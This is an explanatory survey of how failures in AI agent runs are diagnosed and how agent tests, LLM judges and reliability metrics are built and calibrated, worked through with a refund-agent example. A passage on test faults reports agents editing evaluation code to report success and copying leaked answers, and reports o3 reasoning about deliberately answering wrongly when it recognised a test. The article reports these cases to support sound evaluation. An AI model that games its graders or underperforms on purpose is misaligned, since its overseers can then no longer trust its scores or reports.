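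AgentRx looks for broken rules. A model uses the failed trace, the tool definitions and any company policy to write constraints that the run should satisfy. Code or another model checks each constraint at each step where it applies. A judge then reads the trace with a list of violations and the evidence for each. For the shop, one constraint might be that the refunded order must match the delivery the customer described, and step 3 would violate it.

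Barke and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 39 failed customer-service runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of the tests Advani used. AgentRx found the critical step in 42.7% of them. The same judge without the violations found it in 29.9%, and an adapted Who&When prompt found it in 18.8%. On 44 Magentic-One traces, AgentRx's gain over its own judge was smaller, from 32.6% to 36.4%. A cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once also reached 42.7% on tau-bench. It cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

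A violation can be real without being the cause of the failure. In one trace, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on having the file. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

About three quarters of the text in coding traces is tool output, and most of that is irrelevant to the failure. TrajAudit hides any output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". A model then investigates, starting from the report of the failed test, and can reopen any hidden output. On RootSE, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.0% of runs, against 30.4% for the best earlier methods. Without the test report, accuracy fell to 34.3%. A refund agent's trace has no such report. The keyword filter would also hide a tool result that wrongly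 reads "success", so the model would see that result only if it reopened it.

### Signals from inside a model

People need about 20 minutes to label one trace, so several groups have looked for methods that learn without step labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses runs that are known to have failed but have no label showing which step went wrong. Its method, SOAP, passes each step through a model whose internals can be inspected and extracts the list of numbers the model uses to represent that step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns across many of these lists describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of those patterns and gives a high error score, S, to any step that fits them poorly.

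Later steps often look worse than the one that started the trouble, as the rejection does at step 4. SOAP therefore passes some of their score backwards:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i)

B(i) is the average score of the steps after i, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links each one to step i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that average to add.

With the model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short Who&When traces and 34.5% of the traces from the hand-built system. The best competing method on the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. Each figure covers half of the traces, so the hand-built results come from only 29. Passing scores backwards added about eight points on the short traces but only one on the hand-built system's traces. The researchers also used labels on a fifth of the traces to choose SOAP's settings, so the method isn't entirely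 label-free.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) learns only from successful runs and looks for departures from them. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, it found 10.1% of the decisive steps in the hand-built traces. Oh and colleagues need no extra training at all. They compare two versions of one model, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. An action a in situation s gets the score

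A(s, a) = β · log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the earlier and later versions give to the action, and β is a constant. A low score marks a step that training made less likely. On Who&When, this came close to a model trained specifically for attribution. It requires access to both versions, and most providers do not release the intermediate ones.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models answer so poorly when asked directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at the end of each step and estimates whether that step is the decisive one. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. On the hand-built traces, the probe found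 it in 28.6% and the best prompt in 7.1%. The researchers concluded that models hold the answer internally but fail to express it.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model saw none. The probe may also have learned the annotators' habits about where in a run to place an error. In a more persuasive second experiment, the researchers found components whose attention tended to fall on the decisive step and connected them to components that shape the written answer. On the same model, this raised accuracy to 30.2% on the short traces and 10.7% on the hand-built ones. The method needs no label for a new trace, although the researchers used labels to choose the components.

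The study's baseline results are the most useful to an engineer. With ordinary prompting, five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the exact step in 43–52% of the short traces and 25–39% of the hand-built ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues call the advantage over small open models modest on the hand-built traces, but the small models scored 0–11% there. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 hand-built traces, which is too few to rank the five models reliably. Their overall level matters more, because plain prompting of a strong 2026 model now scores in the same range as FALAT and SOAP on weaker models. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better models. Testing this would require running the elaborate methods and the plain prompt on the same strong model and traces.

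### What the labels can support

The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the traces and found 14 of the labels doubtful. Nine of those traces contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent asked for a click on a button that did not exist, and the other clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. These groups are small, but some of the answers counted as model errors are probably disagreements with the label that a second panel of experts would share.

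Researchers can avoid guessing which step caused a failure by inserting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed traces. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the cause known in advance, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these traces still have several acceptable answers. The additional traces are still useful because the original Who&When covers few kinds of agent and task, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out. To get cleaner labels for RootSE, Wang, Xie and Huo kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which removed 262 of the 364 candidates left at that stage. TrajAudit's 52% therefore applies to failures that are more likely than most to have a single cause.

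An exact-step score also makes sense only if some step was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. In Barke and colleagues' 170 traces, annotators attributed 45 failures to missing information from the user, a missing tool, a safety block or a system fault. Missing information was the largest category in the customer-service runs, with 13 of 39 failures. AgentRx classified none of these 13 correctly in the configurations the paper breaks down by category.

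The original headphones case belongs with these. The agent chose the right order, and the false "success" came from the payment tool. Requesting the refund a second time could have rescued the run, but an agent that did so routinely would pay many customers twice. The useful repair is to make the harness wait for a ledger entry. That safeguard would also have stopped the false message in the two-order run, even though the decisive error there was the choice of order. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that poor system design and coordination in teams of agents can do as much harm as a single model's mistakes.

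### How much accuracy is enough

A tool that suggests which step caused a failure can save an engineer time even if it is usually wrong. Barke and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes to read a customer-service trace. Suppose checking a suggested step takes three minutes and the suggestion is right with probability p. If the engineer reads the whole trace whenever the suggestion is wrong, she spends 3 + 20(1 − p) minutes on average, so the tool saves time if p exceeds 3/20, or 15%. At AgentRx's accuracy of 42.7%, she would spend about 14.5 minutes instead of 20.

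A suggested step that is close to the error also helps, because whoever checks it will naturally read the steps around it. TrajAudit came within three steps of the labelled error in 65.7% of runs. The three 2025 strategies were unreliable on any single trace, but Zhang and colleagues found that, across many traces, all three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures.

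The calculation holds only if she can recognise a bad suggestion. A tool that points to the rejected payment at step 4 might lead her to add a check for closed cards, and the agent would keep choosing the wrong order. She needs a correct explanation as much as the correct step. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, TrajAudit found the step in 55.9% of runs but gave the right explanation in only 45.9%.

A system that repairs itself has no person to reject a bad suggestion, so it needs a way to test each one. For the refund agent, that means saved states to return to, a copy of the payment system where mistakes move no real money, and a check of the ledger that does not rely on the agent's own report. It also needs enough replays to tell a working repair from a rerun that succeeded by chance. Even at 52% accuracy, the system picks the wrong step almost half the time, and these tests let it reject those edits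 and try other steps until it finds the right one.

A successful replay still fixes only one run. Huo and colleagues warn that feedback can be too vague to help the agent on its next attempt or too specific to help with related failures. For example, "Use the June order" would fix this customer's refund but wouldn't help the agent with the next customer who has two orders.

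## How agent tests are built and when their scores can be trusted

To find out whether a fix also helps the next customer, the shop needs a test it can run on any version of the agent.

### One refund test, step by step

A test for the lost headphones refund takes six steps to build and run. The terms and most of the advice come from Anthropic's guide.

1. **Write the task.** A customer says her headphones arrived broken last week and asks for her $120 back. The task specifies the order, the refund policy and what must be true at the end: the payment ledger holds exactly one $120 refund for her order, and the agent's last message agrees with the ledger. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt. If the policy didn't say whether she has to send a photo, they might not.
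2. **Set up a clean environment.** Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the shop's database and a stand-in for the payment service. The stand-in loses the first refund request but returns "success", as the real service did. With a shared database, the second attempt might find the order already refunded, and an agent that rightly refused to pay twice would fail. Leftovers can also help an agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the code history from earlier attempts.
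3. **Write a reference solution.** This is a worked answer that passes every grader. Here the agent requests the refund, checks the ledger, finds nothing, resends the request under the same reference number so that the service can't pay twice, and replies once the entry appears. If the stand-in lost every request, no agent could pass, and writing the solution would expose the mistake.
4. **Run a trial.** The agent attempts the task once, usually with a second model playing the customer.
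5. **Apply the graders.** Each one checks part of the trace or the outcome.
6. **Compute the score.** The shop can require every grader to pass, or give partial credit to an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to pay her. It also needs repeated trials, because runs vary.

Suppose the agent repeats the original failure in a trial and never opens the ledger. The verdict depends on the evidence each grader has.

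| Grader | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks the database | Final state of the ledger | Fail: there is no refund |
| Code that checks tool calls | Tools used and their inputs | Pass: the order and amount are correct |
| LLM judge of the final message | The request and the reply | Pass: the reply is polite and resolves the complaint |
| LLM judge of the whole trace | Every message and tool result | Probably pass, unless its instructions require a ledger check |
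| Person reading the conversation | What the customer and agent wrote | Probably pass |

The shop also needs tasks in which the right answer is to refuse, or it may end up with an agent that refunds everyone. These tasks are easy to grade badly. In some tau-bench tasks, the customer asks for something that policy forbids, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that returns nothing passes them. A better grader would also check that the agent looked up the order and gave the customer the correct reason for refusing.

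### What code, models and people can grade

Grading with code costs little and gives the same result every time, but it checks only conditions that someone has written down. A model can grade tone, or an explanation with many acceptable wordings. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compares the two methods at a refund desk and shows that they differ in other ways too.

Mohammadi wrote a script that handles every refund request correctly, then inserted one fault at a time, such as skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount or adding an invented promise to the reply. This produced 400 labelled runs, 300 faulty and 100 clean. Eight coded rules caught every fault in four of the six types and none in the other two, because no rule checked the reply or required the policy lookup. The rules raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

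A 14-billion-parameter judge model that read only the request and the reply could not detect the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical in both cases. Teams that measure only how many faults a judge flags would miss this, so they also need to run the judge on matching correct runs.

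The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the clean runs. It still caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. In one run the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace, and the judge worked through all six steps and still passed the run. A refund test may therefore need a separate grader that compares each claim in the reply with the record.

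Step-checking also worked less well on mistakes that an agent made by itself. When Mohammadi let a model run the refund desk, the judge flagged 6 of the 13 runs that the coded checks had marked as faulty. In most of the runs it missed, the agent stopped early but wrote as if it had resolved the request. The inserted faults did not include this kind of failure.

Human graders are slower and more expensive than automated ones, and they don't always agree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of phone-operating agents and marked each run as a success or failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. Human graders are most useful for criteria that need judgement and for checking the automated graders.

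### When the path is part of the result

A correct ledger doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer's identity before paying her. Engineers disagree about how many of the agent's steps a test should grade.

Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. A refund agent, for example, can reasonably read the policy before or after it looks up the order. Mohammadi's results support the warning. A rule that enforced the expected sequence caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy lookup, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other rules.

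Grading only the outcome can also count flawed runs as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that tau-bench had scored as successes, checking whether the agent followed policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these requirements. In retail, counting only the runs that met all of them lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%. Mistral Large 3 fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi K2 Thinking, a model it had beaten on outcomes alone.

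GPT-5 was the judge, so the researchers read all 131 successes it flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of the flags. This check covers false alarms but not violations that GPT-5 missed. Several requirements also concern what the agent told the customer. Misinforming a customer about refund rights is arguably a bad outcome, even if the database is correct.

Not every broken rule matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score. The paper counts writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message as a violation. This happened in 128 of 140 Claude runs, but few shops would reject a correct refund because of it.

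A sensible dividing line is whether breaking the rule would matter even if the final database were right. For the refund agent, at least four requirements meet that standard:

- **Identity.** The agent must verify the customer before it discloses order details or moves money. If it skips the check and she turns out to be the real customer, it was lucky.
- **Eligibility.** It must confirm that policy allows the refund before it pays.
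- **Consent.** It must get the customer's agreement before a step she might not want, such as cancelling the rest of her order.
- **Forbidden actions.** It must not open another customer's account, or refund the wrong order and then reverse the payment.

Graders can enforce these without prescribing every step. A rule that identity verification must come somewhere before `issue_refund` lets the agent do everything else in any order. Anthropic's own sample refund test requires an identity check, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

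### How often judges misread agents

A live service usually has no list of correct final states to compare with, so many teams rely on an LLM judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations to test whether the judge is a fair substitute. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time.

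Some of the disagreements were serious. In a sample of 120 conversations, human annotators found 11 in which the agent had changed the database against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation that should have been kept. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even with the policy document in its prompt. A stronger model passed 6 without the document. With it, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

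A simple check that uses no model caught all 11. It compares whether the task required a database change with whether one occurred. Someone must decide in advance whether each task requires a change, which is rarely possible for live traffic, and the check would miss a refund of the wrong amount.

Advani asked five models to distinguish false successes from real ones, using several prompts. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the problem was that judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Giving them the full task specification did not solve the problem. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

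A basic classifier that looks at word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Reviewers who read only the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier needs little compute and can help reviewers choose which conversations to read, but it can't determine whether a refund happened.

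Judges do better with more evidence. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two ways of judging simulated customer-service runs, 40.2% of which had failed. Among the runs accepted by a judge given the customer's goal and every tool call, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% for a judge given only the conversation. The judge with more evidence also ranked 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as the programmatic checks. But when two configurations differed by less than ten percentage points in true success rate, as two versions of the same agent often will, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

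Sometimes the judge notices a fault but the score doesn't reflect it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality gate on a deployed agent that takes food orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none. In a later set of 220, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had only three headings, and the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores, because its developers had set it to fail only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed check.

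Running a judge several times does little to correct errors it makes consistently. Mohammadi took the majority verdict from three runs of the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain. For most of the invented promises that the majority verdict missed, none of the three runs had flagged anything.

### Calibrating a judge against human labels

A team can still use an imperfect judge if it measures how often the judge is wrong. To do this, people mark each run in a sample as a pass or a fail against the same criterion the judge uses, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good runs it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad runs it fails.

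Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the judge's score. The judge passes most good runs and, by mistake, some bad ones, so

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of the refund agent's runs, and calibration gives a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The true pass rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. In 1,000 runs, about 862 are good and 138 are bad. The judge passes about 845 of the good runs and 55 of the bad ones, for a total of 900. The agent's true failure rate is therefore about 13.8%, which is 38% higher than the 10% in the raw results.

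The corrected figure is uncertain because the calibration sample is small. If the shop had labelled 100 good runs and 50 bad ones, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula would run from about 80% to 94%. That range includes the original 90%, so the shop couldn't be sure that the raw score was too high. Running thousands more tests would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 150 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide whether more good or more bad examples would narrow the interval faster.

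The correction becomes unreliable when the judge can barely distinguish good runs from bad, because the denominator approaches zero and small calibration errors produce large errors in the result. A gate that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei found that their ordering agent's gate was such a gate, so no calculation could recover the true defect rate from its scores.

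Reusing one calibration for different agents is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a model judge two other models' answers to biology exam questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, a shared calibration produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that agents raise the same problem, because a judge's error rate can depend on the kind of runs an agent produces. A software update can also change the error rate. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the program that serves the model, the judge flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33.

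Calibration also depends on asking people the right question. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so their ratings gave almost no information about success. The judges closely reproduced the human ratings, so a team could calibrate a judge carefully and still end up measuring how pleasant the agent sounds. The people who label runs of the refund test therefore need to see the ledger.

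### Faults in the tests

A low score may result from flaws in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness.

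Bad grading probably explains less than half of that increase. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute a 17% underestimate to overly strict grading, which suggests the new harness made the larger difference. A reader could easily have attributed the harness's limits to the model.

Kirgis and colleagues also found errors and ambiguities in tau-bench's airline tasks. They report that these flaws made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents can pass all five attempts at a task. A deterministic grader repeats any error in its answer key, so the benchmark's scores can be wrong even though Rabanser and colleagues describe its scoring as rigorous and deterministic.

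Errors can raise scores as well. In some of the tau-bench runs Cao and colleagues read, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. Reading traces is the most direct way to find such problems. Anthropic doesn't accept a score until someone has read some of the traces, and it considers a task probably broken if no agent passes it in many attempts.

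Agents can also exploit a grader. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where agents found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, copied fixes from a project's later code history, or edited the evaluation code to report success. A refund agent with permission to write to the test ledger could add the expected row without sending a payment. The shop should therefore block the agent's access to the grader and its answers, and check a payment record the agent can't edit.

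A subtler problem is that an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues cite one case in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, reasoned that a very good score on physics questions would be penalised and that it should answer some incorrectly on purpose. In another case they cite, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. These examples show that a model can reason this way, but not how often this happens or whether it affects customer-service tests. A refund agent might behave more carefully if every customer were called "Test User". The shop can make its test orders resemble real ones and compare how often the agent skips identity checks in tests and with real customers.

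If the shop deals with all of this and the agent scores 97%, the shop can say that this model, in this harness, left the correct refund in the ledger in 97% of attempts at these tasks, with this simulated customer and this stand-in payment service.

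## Measuring reliability with repeated runs, altered conditions and injected faults

The 97% is an average, measured with one wording of each request and one set of tools. To find out how consistent and robust the agent is, the shop has to repeat each task, change the conditions and deliberately make the tools fail.

### Repeating the same task

Pass@k and pass^k both summarise repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, because a shop can't try a refund five times and keep the best result.

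If c of n trials at a task succeed, the paper estimates the two numbers as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averages them over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With eight successes in ten trials, there are 252 ways to choose five trials, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but that shortcut is too high on average.

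Rabanser and colleagues add a score for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency score is the average over tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

To see how these differ, suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

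| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B is the better choice if someone can check five attempts and use the best one. For refunds, the shop would prefer agent A and have a person handle the two kinds of request that agent A can't. Pass^k doesn't replace outcome consistency, because it also falls when an agent can't do the task. An agent that fails every time has a pass^k of 0 but an outcome consistency of 1.

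Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at tau-bench's retail tasks but had a pass^8 of 25%. If the model had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

A consistency score computed from only a few runs is too high on average. With K runs per task, its expected value is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. Over five runs, agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0.

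According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the same researchers' results, the consistency formula in their preprint gave zero to any task whose runs did not all end the same way, so four successes in five scored no better than three. The version published at ICML uses (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate, so its consistency scores are not comparable with those in the preprint.

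Two agents with the same outcomes can still take different paths. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by comparing every pair of runs at a task. One score is 1 minus the average difference in the mix of actions, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes match. Another is 1 minus the average difference in their order, which is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For resources, they divide the standard deviation of cost, time or tool calls by its mean, average these ratios and compute

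resource consistency = exp(−average ratio)

If each resource's standard deviation is half its mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, paths and resources equally.

### Altered conditions, stated confidence and broken rules

A robustness score compares success rates with and without a change:

robustness = min(success rate with the change / normal success rate, 1)

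Rabanser and colleagues score an agent by dividing its pass rate under altered conditions by its pass rate under the original ones. If the refund agent passes 80% of its tasks as written and 72% when customers phrase the same requests differently, it scores 0.90 for reworded requests. They calculate separate scores for reworded requests, changed data formats and failing tools, then average the three. Because each score is a ratio, a weak agent can get a perfect score by doing equally badly in both conditions.

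Predictability depends on the confidence that the agent states after a run. Let c be that confidence, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To measure calibration, the researchers group runs with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in the group and N is the total. If the agent is 90% confident about each of 100 refunds and gets 70 right, its calibration is 0.80. Even if it got exactly 90 right, the shop could not tell from these confidence scores which ten to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent was more confident about the success, the same AUROC measure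 that Advani used for judges. The overall predictability score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)².

The safety score starts from the risk of breaking a rule:

violation risk = P(violation) × average severity when there is a violation

safety = 1 − violation risk

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If a run contains several violations, only the worst counts.

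Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out, because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs has a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with the other three scores would make the agent look better. They treat any fall in safety as a reason for concern, whatever happens to the other scores.

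The safety score itself has the same problem. An agent that sends money to a stranger in 1% of runs and one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% both score 0.99. The shop should therefore look at how often each type of violation occurs and set a limit for the worst ones.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The second was a set of airline customer service tasks from tau-bench, limited to the 26 out of 50 that an earlier audit had cleared of errors.

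Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its output, to zero where possible. They changed one condition at a time. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. To test changes in format, the researchers renamed fields such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and rewrote times such as "14:00" as "2:00 PM". In the fault test, a wrapper around the tools triggered faults in 20% of calls. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

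Across these releases, average success rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended questions allow more ways to fail.

**Consistency** remained low. Agents usually took similar kinds of actions across runs, but in a different order. The time and computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

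**Robustness** was nearly perfect when tools failed or formats changed. It was lower when requests were reworded, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

**Predictability** improved only partly. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but they got better at telling successful runs from failed ones only on the airline tasks. On GAIA, that ability stayed flat or got worse.

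**Safety** improved too, with fewer violations by recent models, most of them of low or moderate severity.

The table compares three of the models on the airline tasks, using figures from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
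| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with no violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

With only 26 tasks, small differences mean little, and larger ones still need careful interpretation. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect robustness scores show only that it did no worse than its usual 20.5% success rate. GPT-5.5's better calibration may owe more to its higher success rate than to better self-assessment. Rabanser and colleagues found every agent overconfident on these tasks. If both models were overconfident throughout, the scores imply an average stated confidence of about 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5, so confidence hardly changed while the success rate moved closer to it. The gain in discrimination is stronger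 evidence of better self-assessment, because an agent can't achieve it by stating the same confidence every time.

The near-perfect scores for tool faults are limited evidence that the agents can handle such faults. According to the published code outline, the wrapper made up to three attempts to recover from each fault, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls would therefore have returned a fault to the agent. About 90% of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and server errors. Incomplete data, which often led agents to invent answers in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, made up 5%. The listed faults did not include a false "success".

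The measurements are also limited because the researchers used only one harness for each benchmark and had a model judge safety. They warn that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings that maximise success. While preparing the final version, they found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left in the working folder and from copies online. They blocked access to both before producing the published results, because an agent that copies an answer can look both accurate and consistent.

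The study's most recent models date from spring 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) includes later ones and ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks that involve business software. GPT-5.2, which is in both studies, succeeded in 46.3% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 11.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 58.3% and 46.9%, gains of 12 and 35 points. On these tasks, consistency therefore improved much more than the earlier results would suggest.

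Other recent models didn't show the same gain. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Even the highest pass^20, from Claude Opus 5, was only 47.5%. The pass^20 figures are probably a little high, because the benchmark doesn't use the unbiased estimate from the tau-bench paper. For example, GPT-5.2 has a reported pass^20 of 11.8%, but it succeeded in all 20 trials on only 44 tasks, or 8.7% of them.

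### Could capability make reliability redundant?

Separate reliability tests are useful as long as agents sometimes fail, because two agents with the same success rate can still differ as much as agents A and B. Rabanser and colleagues accept that better models could eventually make these tests unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain. But they note that agents remain far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

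Under the consistency formula, an agent with an average success rate of 80% can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The lowest possible score rises to 0.81 at a 95% success rate and 0.96 at 99%, so outcome consistency becomes less informative as agents improve.

The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. A 99% success rate on neatly worded requests doesn't show how the agent handles messy ones, what happens when a tool returns false information, or whether the remaining 1% are late refunds or payments to strangers. The four dimensions overlap with capability to different degrees, and the shop should be least willing to infer safety from an average.

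An agent can have a high reliability score and still get most answers wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answered 25.7% of the questions correctly and one that answered 76.2% correctly both have an overall reliability of 0.82. A team also has to decide which scores it wants to be high. High consistency, for example, would make a brainstorming assistant less useful if it meant producing the same ideas every time.

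### How many runs are enough
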